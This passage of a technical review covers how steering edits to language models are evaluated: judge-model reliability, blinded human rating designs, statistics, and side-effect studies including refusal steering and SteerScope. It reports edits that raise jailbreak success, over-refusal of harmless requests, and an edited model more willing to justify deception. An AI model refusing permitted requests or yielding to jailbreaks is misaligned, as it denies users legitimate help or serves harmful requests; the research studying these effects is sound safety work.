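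The correction for chance agreement depends on how often the annotators said that steering had worked. If they and the judge both said so for half the pairs, the judge's 82% agreement with them corresponds to a kappa of 0.64, and an alpha of 0.78 means that any two annotators agreed on about 89% of pairs. If both said so for 80% of pairs, the judge's kappa would be only 0.44, and two annotators would have agreed on about 93%. The higher share is plausible, since the judges in the main experiment counted SAE steering as successful in 76% of competition mathematics cases and 87% of science cases. With either share, the judge agreed with the annotators less often than the annotators agreed with each other.

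The judge was wrong on 18% of pairs. It can still show that steering often works, but it gives weaker support for the study's finding that SAE features beat the next-best method by about 15 percentage points. If its errors affected both methods equally, they would have made the gap look smaller than it is, but if they favoured SAE features, they could have produced much of it. The researchers would need to measure the judge's errors separately for each method to tell which happened.

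The sample is also too small to compare strategies. The judge's answers matched people's on 75% of pairs for planning and 85% for two other strategies, but each strategy had only 40 pairs, so a ten-point difference could easily be chance.

Fan and colleagues used the largest sample, with 100 answers for each combination of three models and two steering methods. If the judge matches people on 90% of those answers, the margin of error is about six points, which is small enough to detect a judge that fails badly on one model. The three labels are also more informative than a single pass rate, because they distinguish answers that lack the concept from answers that no longer address the prompt.

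However, the 600 answers cover 150 concepts, about four each, so they can't show whether the judge handles any particular concept well. Many of the concepts are also easy to recognise, such as using emojis or asking a clarifying question. Fan and colleagues decided against AxBench's concepts because many were too specific, such as "terms related to multi-layer structures or systems". Automatic SAE feature labels are often that specific, and people may find them much harder to judge than the use of emojis.

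*MetaSteer* reports the table's only check of AxBench's judge, GPT-4o-mini. One postgraduate student rated 25 AxBench outputs and 25 from another test. The ICC of 0.70 measures only consistency, so it would not reveal a judge that always scored too high. If each output counts once, the 95% interval is about 0.53 to 0.82. Ratings from one annotator also cannot separate the judge's mistakes from that person's habits.

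Small differences in ratings can greatly change the score when a formula combines them. In one published example, the model had to say which clothes drawers to have while using scientific terms about research findings. The table shows AxBench's harmonic mean of the ratings for each of two answers.

| Answer | Rater | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a prompted model | Judge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
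| | Person | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| From a model trained with DPO | Judge | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| | Person | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

The judge and the person differ on only two of the six ratings, by one point each. But the second answer leads by 1.0 in the judge's ratings and by 0.3 in the person's.

### Why equal agreement is not equal validity

A judge model can agree with human ratings as often as a second person does and still give the wrong result for an edit. For example, careful human ratings might find the concept in 30 of 100 edited answers and 30 of 100 unedited answers, so the edit had no effect on how often the concept appears. A second person disagrees with those ratings on 20 answers, wrongly marking the concept as present in five and absent in five in each group. This person still counts 30 and 30. A judge model also disagrees on 20 answers, but all 20 are edited answers wrongly marked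 as containing the concept. Its counts are 50 and 30, a false effect of 20 percentage points.

Both agree with the careful ratings 90% of the time, and the judge has a slightly higher kappa, 0.78 against the second person's 0.76. Agreement statistics don't show where the errors fall, which is what matters when measuring an edit.

Estimating the judge's error rates separately for the edited and unedited models' answers would reveal the false effect, but it takes more ratings than most studies collect. If the judge wrongly sees the concept in 10% of answers that lack it, estimating this rate to within five percentage points takes about 140 such answers from each model.

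People and judges can also share a bias. In the reasoning study, the judge's instructions describe the task as evaluating an intervention and label the two texts "Before Intervention" and "After Intervention". The study does not report hiding this information from the human annotators or showing them the texts in random order. If the annotators and the judge both expect the steered text to show more of the strategy, their agreement will be high even where both are wrong.

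The wording of the question matters too. The judge in that study counts how often the strategy appears in each text, and steering succeeds only if the count goes up, so ties count as failures. If 30% of pairs tied and an edit was equally likely to raise or lower the count in the rest, it would succeed in about 35% of pairs, so 50% is the wrong baseline.

A good judge can still have low agreement with individual people. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.6 because each makes independent errors, even a judge that perfectly matched the average opinion of a large group would correlate at only $\sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.77$ with either of them. A judge that correlates with each person at 0.6 agrees with them as well as they agree with each other. But a person's random errors tend to cancel over many answers, while a judge that consistently misunderstands the concept will repeat the same error in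 all of them.

### A blinded paired study

People can also measure the edit directly, by comparing edited and unedited answers to the same prompts. For the Eiffel Tower edit, a sound procedure would be:

1. Choose 200 different prompts and generate one answer to each from the edited model and one from the unedited model, with the same decoding settings.
2. Add about 40 pairs in which both answers come from the unedited model.
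3. Remove anything that identifies the model, shuffle the pairs, and choose at random which answer goes on the left.
4. Have at least three people rate every pair without seeing each other's ratings.
5. Decide before anyone starts how to count ties and which question provides the main result.

The raters answer three separate questions:

| Question | Possible answers | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
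| Which text answers the request better? | Left, right or no difference | Quality |
| What other differences do you notice? | Free text | Side effects no one expected |
| Which text refers more to the Eiffel Tower? | Left, right or no difference | The intended change |

A single question about which answer is "better" would mix these up. Some raters would reward the tower and others would penalise it, and their ratings could cancel out.

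Raters should answer the tower question only after they have answered the other two for every pair, or a different group should answer it. Anyone who knows that the tower is the target will look for it and may ignore everything else.

A "no difference" option means raters don't have to guess when they can't tell two answers apart. Forced guesses add noise and pull the result towards 50%, which makes a real but occasional effect harder to see. The pairs of unedited answers show how often raters report a difference between two samples from the same model. They can also show whether raters tend to choose the text on the left.

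Blinding works less well for strong edits, because raters can recognise them. After reading several answers that bring up Paris unprompted, a rater will know which model wrote them. Mixing in pairs from edits to other features makes the pattern harder to learn. The researcher can also ask raters at the end to guess which answers came from an edited model. If they often guess correctly, the quality ratings are less trustworthy, because raters may mark down any answer they recognise as edited. Correct guesses don't undermine the tower question, since noticing the tower is part of what it measures.

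Using several raters makes the result for each pair more reliable. If one rater's ICC is $\rho$, the average of $k$ raters has an ICC of

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

In a separate part of *MetaSteer*, six language models rated 150 cases. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which measures how reliable the ratings are, was 0.41 for a single model and 0.80 for the average of six, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. The formula gives 0.67 for the average of three. It also applies to human raters, but averaging reduces only errors that differ between raters. If all the raters know which answer is edited, they can share a bias that averaging won't remove.

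### How many pairs are enough

If raters favour the edited answer in 120 of 200 independent pairs, its share is 60%. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/200}$, or about 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 53% to 67%. An edit with no effect would have a share of 50%, which lies outside this interval.

That calculation needs one verdict per pair, such as the majority vote of its three raters. Counting all 600 ratings separately would give an interval of 56% to 64%, which is too narrow.

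The confidence interval should be wider when prompts are reused. With 20 prompts, ten pairs for each and a correlation of 0.3 between verdicts on the same prompt, the variance is $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$ times as large. The interval then runs from about 47% to 73%, which includes 50%, so the same 120 votes are compatible with no effect.

When raters can declare a tie, the counts of wins, losses and ties are more informative than a single percentage. Suppose raters favour the edited answer in 90 pairs and the unedited answer in 50, and see no difference in 60. Counting each tie as half a win, as Wu and colleagues do for their win rates, gives 60%, with an interval of about 54% to 66%. Leaving the ties out gives 64%, but hides that raters saw no difference in 30% of pairs.

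About 200 independent pairs without ties are enough to detect a true share of 60% in four out of five studies. Detecting a true share of 55% equally often takes almost 800 pairs, or 2,400 ratings if three people rate each pair. At two minutes per rating, that is 80 hours of reading for one edit at one strength. Researchers will therefore usually have to use a judge model to choose the strength and have people rate only the final comparison.

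## Testing for side effects on chosen behaviours

An edit can produce its intended effect and still make the model worse at arithmetic or more willing to help with a crime. Ratings for concept, instruction and fluency would miss most of these side effects, so researchers choose other behaviours in advance and test the model on them with and without the edit. Duan points out that people usually discover side effects only after making the edit, because there is no easy way to predict which features will steer the model without them.

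### General, control and robust specificity

An edit is specific if it changes only the property the researcher wants to change. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) distinguish three kinds of specificity. General specificity means the edit preserves the model's fluency and its performance on unrelated tasks. Control specificity means it preserves behaviours closely related to the target. Robust specificity means it preserves those related behaviours even when the inputs change, for example when a user tries to trick the model.

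The table applies these ideas to the Eiffel Tower edit.

| Kind of specificity | Possible test | Side effect it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| General | School maths problems and a multiple-choice knowledge test | Lower accuracy |
| Control | Questions about other landmarks | The model moves Tokyo Tower to Paris |
| Robust | The same landmark questions in Korean, or late in a long conversation | Mistakes that short English questions don't trigger |

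Checking that an edit still works on new inputs does not test for side effects. The edited model might mention the Eiffel Tower just as often in Korean but make far more mistakes about other towers.

Each test's result is the change from the unedited model's score. The general tests can be the same for every edit, but the control tests depend on the edit's target. A good way to choose control tests is to ask what else an imprecise version of the edit would change, and which of those changes would do the most harm.

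### Over-refusal and jailbreaks

Models with safety training often refuse harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé steered four models with up to 8 billion parameters to reduce this over-refusal, testing five methods that compute a direction from example requests. They left out SAE features because these had performed poorly in earlier comparisons. The natural control behaviour is refusing requests that are actually harmful.

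They used 256 examples to compute each direction and 100 more to choose the edit's strength and position. Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, scored the answers to harmful requests. For the robust test, they put each of 25 jailbreaks, which are texts written to get around safety training, in front of each of 100 harmful requests, giving 2,500 prompts.

The table shows the changes for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points, with the unedited model's scores in the top row.

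| Method | Complies with harmless requests that look harmful | MMLU accuracy | Safe answers to harmful requests | Safe answers with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited score | 84% | 55% | 97% | 55% |
| DiffMean | +8 | −7 | −4 | −28 |
| Linear probe | +10 | 0 | −10 | −30 |
| SSV | +4 | −8 | +1 | −19 |
| ReFT-r1 | +5 | +3 | −3 | −23 |
| Partial orthogonalisation | +9 | −1 | −3 | −25 |

Partial orthogonalisation raises compliance with harmless requests by nine points and lowers safety by only three, but the last column shows that safety falls by 25 points when a jailbreak precedes the request. Safety against jailbreaks fell for all 20 combinations of model and method, by between 5 and 30 points. Goyal and Daumé also give these drops as percentages of the starting score, so their 55% for the linear probe is the same drop as the 30 points in the table.

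All the methods in the table had some protection against this. Four learned from examples of refusing harmful requests, and partial orthogonalisation removed the part of its direction that overlaps with justified refusal. Versions without this protection gave similar results.

One possible explanation is that a jailbreak moves a harmful request close to harmless ones in activation space, so an edit that makes the model comply with harmless requests also affects the disguised harmful one. Goyal and Daumé based this explanation on two-dimensional plots of the models' activations, so it is plausible but not proven.

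The 2,500 prompts contain only 25 different jailbreaks, and a different 25 could give a noticeably different average. But a drop in all 20 combinations is unlikely to be due to chance.

The general tests can also miss side effects. Unedited Gemma 2 2B scored 0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, mainly because its answers did not follow the required format. That score could not fall, so the test could not reveal any damage. Goyal and Daumé re-marked the answers more leniently and found that the edited and unedited models did about equally well. On MMLU, the drops of seven and eight points in the table were not statistically significant. If we treat the two models' answers as independent, a test with 500 questions would reliably detect only a drop of about nine points or more. The edits may have done damage that the test was too small to confirm.

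### Anthropic's 29 features

Anthropic carried out the first large test of this kind on SAE features in 2024. The team took 29 features from Claude 3 Sonnet's 34-million-feature SAE, edited them one at a time and ran every test on each. Most of the features concerned social bias or politics, but the list also included refusal and Asian food. Each edit added a constant multiple of the feature direction at every token, including those in the question.

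The team tested general ability with MMLU and PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. On MMLU, they tried nine strengths from −20 to 20, a range they call arbitrary. Accuracy stayed fairly high between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside it. The same range worked for all 29 features, which surprised the team, and the results on PubMedQA were similar.

An edit can change the model's ordinary answers even when accuracy on these tests stays high. In the *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) asked the model to complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question. The unedited model gave six endings, five with a female nurse and one with a male nurse. With the "Gender bias awareness" feature set to 5, still inside the safe range, the model gave one ending and then explained why people often call nurses "she". At 12, it wrote about the shortage of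 men in elementary teaching and never completed the sentence.

The team then looked for other effects within the safe range, using BBQ, a multiple-choice test of nine kinds of social bias, and a set of opinion questions on abortion and immigration. The table shows how some results changed as the strength went from −5 to 5. Where Anthropic gives both end points of a change, the percentage it reports is the difference in percentage points.

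| Feature | Result on the closest topic | Result on another topic |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias up 10% | Age bias up 13% |
| Pro-life, anti-abortion | Anti-abortion answers up 50% | Anti-immigration answers up 21.6% |
| Immigrants taking jobs | Anti-immigration answers changed by 3.9% | Not highlighted |
| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-abortion answers down 47% | Anti-immigration answers down 25% |

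The abortion feature does not appear to activate on text about immigration, yet it changed answers about immigration more than five times as much as the immigration feature did. The gender feature also increased gender bias, though its name might suggest the opposite, which is one of many cases where a feature's label poorly predicts its effect.

Some of these links may come from the model and not from the edit. Durmus and colleagues prompted the unsteered model to hold certain opinions. It chose the anti-immigration answer 16.3% of the time when told to generally support abortion rights, and 51.5% of the time when told to generally oppose abortion. That 35-point gap is larger than the abortion feature's 21.6 points. The two opinions probably go together in the text the model learned from, so anything that shifts one is likely to shift the other. This is a good reason to run the same side-effect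 tests on a prompt that produces the intended effect.

The most encouraging results came from features for neutrality and balance. Turning up the "Multiple perspectives and balance" feature from 0 to 5 lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, and the model remained as accurate on BBQ. "Neutrality and impartiality" lowered all nine bias scores but slightly reduced accuracy. Checking accuracy matters because a model that picked its answers at random would also show no bias. For the same reason, when a political neutrality feature raised anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, the model may have become neutral or merely less decided.

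Anthropic acknowledges several limits to the study. The study used only multiple-choice questions and covered 29 features out of millions. With ten sampled answers per question, the estimated probability of an answer could easily be off by 16 percentage points on a single question, although averaging over many questions reduces this error. Editing features on the question's tokens as well as the answer's may also have made the results less precise.

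Picking out the most striking results also risks mistaking chance for a real effect. The 29 features and nine kinds of bias make 261 pairs, and about 13 of these would pass a significance test at the 5% level even if no feature had any effect. The large effects on opinion questions are unlikely to be chance, but a surprising change in one bias score needs a second test on new questions.

### Steering refusal in Phi-3 Mini

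In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more harmful requests. They asked it how to make a Molotov cocktail and collected the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped each feature to a value of 12 on 250 test prompts and chose feature 22373, which produced the most refusals of unsafe requests.

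The table compares two clamp values with the unedited model and with a system prompt telling the model to act responsibly. Wild Guard and XSTest contain both safe and unsafe requests. In Crescendo, another language model leads up to a harmful request over as many as ten turns.

| Test | Unedited | System prompt | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses unsafe requests (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
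| Refuses safe requests (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Refuses safe requests (XSTest) | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| Crescendo attacks that succeed | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The clamp at 10 raised refusals of unsafe Wild Guard requests by 32 points and refusals of safe ones by 35. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 added only five more points to refusals of unsafe requests, but it added 28 to refusals of safe ones and lowered scores by 23 points on MMLU and 34 on GSM8K.

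O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers, so the scores fell because the model was answering questions incorrectly. On MMLU, it had become much more likely to choose option C. Counting how often each model picks each letter is an easy way to detect this kind of damage.

The Crescendo results are less reliable than the others. With the same system prompt, 29.4% of attacks succeeded in the main experiment and 71.2% in a later one. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of using a language model as the judge. A difference of 10 or 20 points between two columns is therefore weak evidence of a real effect on this test.

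To test whether the damage was specific to refusal, the team amplified feature 216, which makes the model bring up Western philosophy. Benchmark scores sometimes fell even more than with the refusal feature. One answer included the false claim that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The drop in capability therefore isn't necessarily caused by making the model safer.

The SAE's reconstruction error is not the cause either, because the team added the error back during steering. When they replaced the model's activity with the SAE's reconstruction and changed no feature, MMLU fell by only 2.3 points and the other two scores rose slightly. The remaining possible cause is the size of the change that steering makes to the model's activity, which a researcher can test with a matched control.

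Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trade-off, which can worsen abruptly as the strength of the edit changes. The table gives the model's results for one refusal feature at a range of strengths.

| Clamp | Refuses unsafe requests (Wild Guard) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| 1.0 | 67.5% | 66.8% | 83.9% |
| 2.0 | 76.5% | 63.4% | 76.6% |
| 2.5 | 80.0% | 59.1% | 60.7% |
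| 3.0 | 82.2% | 53.1% | 7.1% |

Between 2.5 and 3.0, the MMLU score fell by six points and the GSM8K score by almost 54. A researcher who tested only MMLU would have missed the larger drop. GSM8K may have fallen further because it requires the model to write out a calculation, which can go wrong at any step, while an MMLU answer is a single letter.

O'Brien and colleagues used a fairly small SAE, with 24,576 features, and suggest that a larger one might allow more precise edits. The usual measures of SAE quality can't be relied on to show whether it would. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compared 13 SAEs at the same layer of a Gemma model. Neither the number of active features nor reconstruction quality consistently predicted the balance between safety and usefulness after steering.

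### Changes that ability tests miss

Knowledge and maths tests are popular because they are easy to score, but the largest side effects may be on other behaviours. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered models on refusal, hallucination and bias, then tested them on 18 datasets grouped into nine areas, including reasoning, political views and social behaviours such as flattering the user. None of their five steering methods uses an SAE.

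They summarise the side effects of an edit as its entanglement:

$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y'_d - y_d\right)^2}$$

Here $y_d$ and $y'_d$ are the scores before and after the edit on dataset $d$, and $n$ is the number of datasets outside the steered area. The average entanglement for reasoning was below 2% whichever area the researchers steered. For social behaviours and moral or political judgement, it exceeded 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and reached about 5% in the other two models. Edits meant to reduce hallucination shifted political answers by as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Most of these edits would have seemed harmless if the researchers had used only reasoning tests.

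The edits in *SteeringSafety* were much more restrained than those in Phi-3 Mini, which may explain why their effect on reasoning was tiny by comparison. Siu and colleagues rejected any setting whose average KL divergence from the unedited model exceeded 0.1 on ordinary instructions. Without this limit, the edits for refusal and hallucination worked better, but their entanglement often more than doubled.

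Another way to limit side effects is to apply the edit only to prompts that resemble the target. For refusal, this kept the full effect with about as little entanglement as the KL limit. It worked poorly for bias, because questions about bias looked so much like ordinary prompts that the edit was applied too often. An evaluation of such an edit should include prompts near the boundary between target and ordinary prompts, where the edit is most likely to be wrongly applied or withheld.

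### SteerScope

Most studies so far cover a few methods or a few steering strengths. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues released SteerScope, the test suite behind their comparison of steering and prompting. It has 15 metrics and covers 23 methods. One metric measures how strongly the answers express the target concept, and 11 measure side effects. The other three cover new languages and dependence on training data.

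The side-effect metrics are fluency, relevance to the instruction, MMLU, TruthfulQA, language understanding, maths, following precise instructions, two scores for social bias, successful jailbreaks and refusals of harmless requests. For each one, SteerScope compares the edited model with the unedited model on the same prompts and divides the loss by the range of the scale. If $x_{0,j}$ and $x_{\alpha,j}$ are the scores on metric $j$ without the edit and at strength $\alpha$, and $s_j$ is the range, then

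$$d_j(\alpha) = \frac{x_{0,j} - x_{\alpha,j}}{s_j}, \qquad D(\alpha) = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} d_j(\alpha)$$

with the sign of $d_j$ reversed for metrics where lower is better. A composite $D$ of 0.10 means an average loss of 10% of the scale.

Yang and colleagues calculate $D$ at up to 14 strengths for each method and plot it against concept expression. The curve shows how large the side effects are at each level of the intended effect.

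For most methods, a stronger effect came with larger side effects. Every steering method that beat prompting on concept expression also had a higher composite loss than prompting. One of these was A-PSR, which learns to imitate a prompt's effect on the model's activity. In Gemma 2 9B, it raised the concept rating by 1.30 on a scale of 0 to 2, with a composite loss of 0.12.

The two SAE methods, SAE and SAE-A, come from AxBench and did poorly here too. The table shows the changes on English instructions for 50 concepts, with each method at the strength that gave it the best overall score. All ratings run from 0 to 2.

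| Model | Method | Gain in concept | Loss in instruction relevance | Loss in fluency | Gain in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| | SAE | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| | SAE-A | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| | SAE | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| | SAE-A | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

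SAE and SAE-A ranked 16th and 17th of the 23 methods by gain in overall score in the smaller model, and 17th and 18th in the larger one. In the 9B model, both lost more instruction relevance than they gained in concept expression. The SAE score in AxBench might have come partly from concepts that the unedited model's answers already contained. Subtracting the unedited model's score shows that the features do have an effect, though it is small on average.

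These averages are weak evidence about how a carefully chosen feature would perform. SteerScope takes its concepts from automatic feature labels, as AxBench does, and Jørgensen and Hansen got much better results by selecting features with labelled data. Nobody has yet tested the features they selected on all 11 side-effect metrics.

SteerScope also repeats the test with the instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. For the SAE method in the 2B model, the gain in concept expression barely changed, from 0.16 to 0.17, but the side effects roughly doubled. The loss in instruction relevance rose from 0.15 to 0.31, and the loss in fluency rose from 0.13 to 0.28. Testing only concept expression in the other languages would have missed this increase.

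### What an average can hide

A composite score is convenient for ranking methods, but it can hide a serious harm. Suppose an edit raises the success rate of jailbreaks from 5% to 60% and changes nothing else. Averaged over 11 tests, the composite loss is $0.55/11 = 0.05$, the same as for an edit that worsens every test result by five points. Most people would consider the first edit far more dangerous.

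Changes in opposite directions can also cancel in the composite. An edit that makes the model more compliant might reduce refusals of harmless requests by 20 points and increase successful jailbreaks by 20 points, leaving the composite unchanged. Yang and colleagues found that rankings of methods by refusals of harmless requests correlated weakly or even negatively with the rankings from most other metrics.

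Squaring the changes, as Siu and colleagues do, prevents this cancelling and gives more weight to large changes. If one of 16 datasets changes by 40 points and the rest stay the same, the entanglement is 10%, while the plain average is 2.5%. However, squaring counts improvements the same way as damage, so entanglement can't show whether the edited model is better or worse.

Yang and colleagues tested how much the choice of equal weights mattered by drawing a million random sets of weights. With all combinations of weights equally likely, no method beat prompting on both concept expression and composite loss in 99.8% of draws for the 2B model and 99.9% for the 9B model. When the weights were concentrated on a few metrics, those figures fell to 88.6% and 92.1%. Prompting is therefore a safe default for someone who cares about all the metrics, but someone who cares mainly about one or two might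 find a better method.

Averaging can hide a change within a single metric too. SteerScope calculates social bias separately for each concept, from only 20 questions each, and takes the absolute value. Suppose that ten answers each follow or go against a stereotype. An unbiased model would still get an average absolute score of about 0.25 by chance. If an edit made 60% of the answers follow the stereotype, a true bias of 0.2, the average would rise only to about 0.29, so noise would hide most of the change. Pooling the questions across concepts before taking the absolute value would reduce this problem, as long as the edits for different concepts didn't push the bias in opposite directions.

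Testing only on XSTest can make a badly damaged model look usable. With another of O'Brien and colleagues' refusal features clamped to 4, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8% of the safe requests in XSTest, the same rate as the unedited model, and still refused 87% of the unsafe ones. However, its accuracy on GSM8K was only 0.15%.

It is therefore safer to set a limit for each important harm before the test, such as a rise of at most two points in successful jailbreaks. An edit that breaks any limit fails, even if its average is good. The composite can then help choose among the remaining edits.

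### Weak edits that improve scores

Some weak edits make a model slightly better at tasks unrelated to the target. Any small disturbance might help, or the edit's direction might matter. To check, Yang and colleagues reversed the directions in Gemma 2 2B and ran MMLU again. Some of the gains disappeared and others became losses, so a small disturbance alone could not explain the gains.

A simple formula shows how a gain at low strength can fit with damage at high strength. Suppose the change in accuracy, in percentage points, is

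$$\Delta(\alpha) = 2\alpha - \alpha^2$$

The first term depends on the edit's direction, and the second is damage that grows with the edit's size. Accuracy rises by one point at a strength of 1 and falls by three points at −1 and at 3. Detecting both the gain and the damage therefore requires testing weak positive edits as well as negative or strong ones.

Such an improvement is still a side effect, and it may have little to do with knowledge. SteerScope takes MMLU answers from the logits of the options, so an edit could raise accuracy by correcting the unedited model's preference for a particular letter. Shuffling the options would test this. The gains are also averages over 500 concepts, so they may come from something many of the directions share rather than from the concepts themselves.

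Small gains on a single benchmark call for even more caution. In Llama 3.1 8B, clamping the refusal feature to 1.0 raised GSM8K accuracy by five points. But in Phi-3 Mini, replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised GSM8K accuracy by three points with no feature edited. Before crediting such a gain to a feature, a researcher should repeat the test with new samples, with the direction reversed, and with the SAE in place but no edit.

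## Finding unforeseen side effects and predicting them

A fixed set of tests can find only the side effects that someone thought to test for. None of SteerScope's 11 side-effect metrics, for example, would reveal that an edited model had started describing American actors as Albanian political prisoners. A Llama model did something very close to this after researchers changed ten facts in its weights. They noticed because they had searched the model's answers for differences without deciding in advance what to look for.

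Such a search still requires making the edit and generating thousands of answers. Two other studies try to predict side effects beforehand, which could help researchers choose better edits and decide what to test.

### Searching two sets of answers

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* compares a model before and after a change in six steps:

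1. Group prompts by topic. The team used three public collections: Persona, which has 135 ready-made groups of statements about personality, beliefs and goals; TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions they sorted into 15 groups; and BOLD, whose sentence openings from Wikipedia they sorted into 50.
2. Generate answers from both models to the same prompts with the same sampling settings.
3. In each group, set some prompts aside. Show GPT-5 about 20 answers from each model to the remaining prompts and ask it to describe, in at most 100 words, how their content differs. This description is the hypothesis.
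4. Show a cheaper language model the hypothesis and one answer to a prompt from the set-aside part, without revealing which model wrote it. The cheaper model rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model. Repeat this for 80 to 400 answers, half from each model.
5. Test whether the ratings separate the two models, and correct for the number of hypotheses.
6. Ask GPT-5 to summarise the themes that recur in the hypotheses that pass.

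The blinded test matters because GPT-5 can always find some difference between two sets of 20 texts, and describing a difference that arose by chance won't help anyone recognise new answers. The AUC measures how well the ratings separate the two models' answers. Here it is the probability that a random answer from the original model gets a higher rating than a random answer from the changed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

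### Controlling false discoveries

If the two models were the same, about seven of 135 hypotheses would still pass at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 135, which makes even one false pass unlikely but also rejects many real differences.

The team used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which instead limits the false discovery rate: the share of false results to expect among those that pass. Each hypothesis has a p-value, the probability of seeing a separation at least as large if the hypothesis were useless. The procedure sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank $i$ for which

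$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{M}\,q$$

where $q$ is the false discovery rate the researcher will tolerate, here 5%. Every hypothesis up to that rank passes. The table shows the five smallest p-values from an invented set of ten, where the other five are all above 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 |

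The fourth hypothesis is the last one whose p-value is within its limit, so the first four pass, including the third, whose p-value is above its own limit. All five would pass without a correction, and only two would pass under the Bonferroni correction, which sets the limit at 0.005 for every hypothesis.

The AUC a hypothesis needs to pass falls as more hypotheses pass. With 120 ratings per hypothesis, the Bonferroni correction for 135 hypotheses would require an AUC of about 0.68. In one comparison where 108 of the 135 passed, an AUC of 0.59 was enough.

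Rare side effects are much harder to detect. The paper gives a rough formula for the number of ratings a test needs:

$$N \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{3\,(\mathrm{AUC} - 0.5)^2}$$

For a one-sided test at the 5% level that detects a real effect 80% of the time, the two $z$ values are 1.64 and 0.84. Suppose an edit makes the model insult the user in 5% of its answers, while the original model never does. Suppose also that the ratings of all other answers are noise. Even if the rater recognises every insult, the AUC is only 0.525, and detecting it takes about 3,300 ratings before any correction. The method is therefore good at finding changes in a model's typical answers but poor at finding rare, serious failures.

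### Recovering planted personas

To check that the search finds real differences, the team deliberately introduced some by telling Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer as someone with one of 36 traits, such as an interest in music or a belief in Hinduism. They compared its answers with those the same model gave without the instruction. They ran the test four times for each trait and counted only hypotheses from the 35 prompt groups about the other traits.

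In every run, a judge model found at least one hypothesis that matched the planted persona. The judge agreed with two human raters about as well as they agreed with each other. But requiring only one match per run is lenient, because a judge with a 5% false positive rate would find at least one match among 35 hypotheses in 83% of runs. On average, 65% of the prompt groups produced a match, which is better evidence because it is far too many to be chance.

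Recovery was lowest for opposition to LGBTQ rights (10% of groups), which the model tended not to express, and highest for a desire to influence the world (88%). But prompts about LGBTQ rights were among the best for revealing other personas, with a match for 87% of them. Prompts that invite a strong opinion may therefore be useful even when the edit is unrelated to their topic.

Planted personas are an easy test in that the instruction affected most answers. The average AUC was 0.94. A moderate edit to one feature may change the answers much less noticeably.

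### Distillation, knowledge editing and unlearning

The team then examined three real changes, none of which involved an SAE. Reasoning distillation trained Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. Knowledge editing used ROME, a method that rewrites part of a model's weights, to change ten facts in Llama 3 8B. Unlearning trained Llama 2 7B to forget Harry Potter. The table shows the average number of hypotheses that passed across three runs, with their average AUC in brackets.

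| Change | Persona | BOLD | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 of 135 (0.74) | 25.3 of 50 (0.70) | 12.7 of 15 (0.71) |
| Knowledge editing | 41 of 135 (0.63) | 37.3 of 50 (0.71) | 12.7 of 15 (0.71) |
| Unlearning | 0 of 135 | 10 of 50 (0.59) | 0.7 of 15 (0.58) |

The distilled model reasoned step by step and kept to the question, as one would expect. It also described itself as an AI more often and rejected harmful ideas more consistently.

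Knowledge editing had stranger effects. One of the ten edits made the model say that the theatre director Abel Seyler died in Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model then brought up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in unrelated answers and portrayed entertainers as exiles and dissidents. It also wrote in the style of a psychological questionnaire and was more likely to justify deception. Its score on a standard test, which compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" on the Persona statements, changed by only about 0.015 on average.

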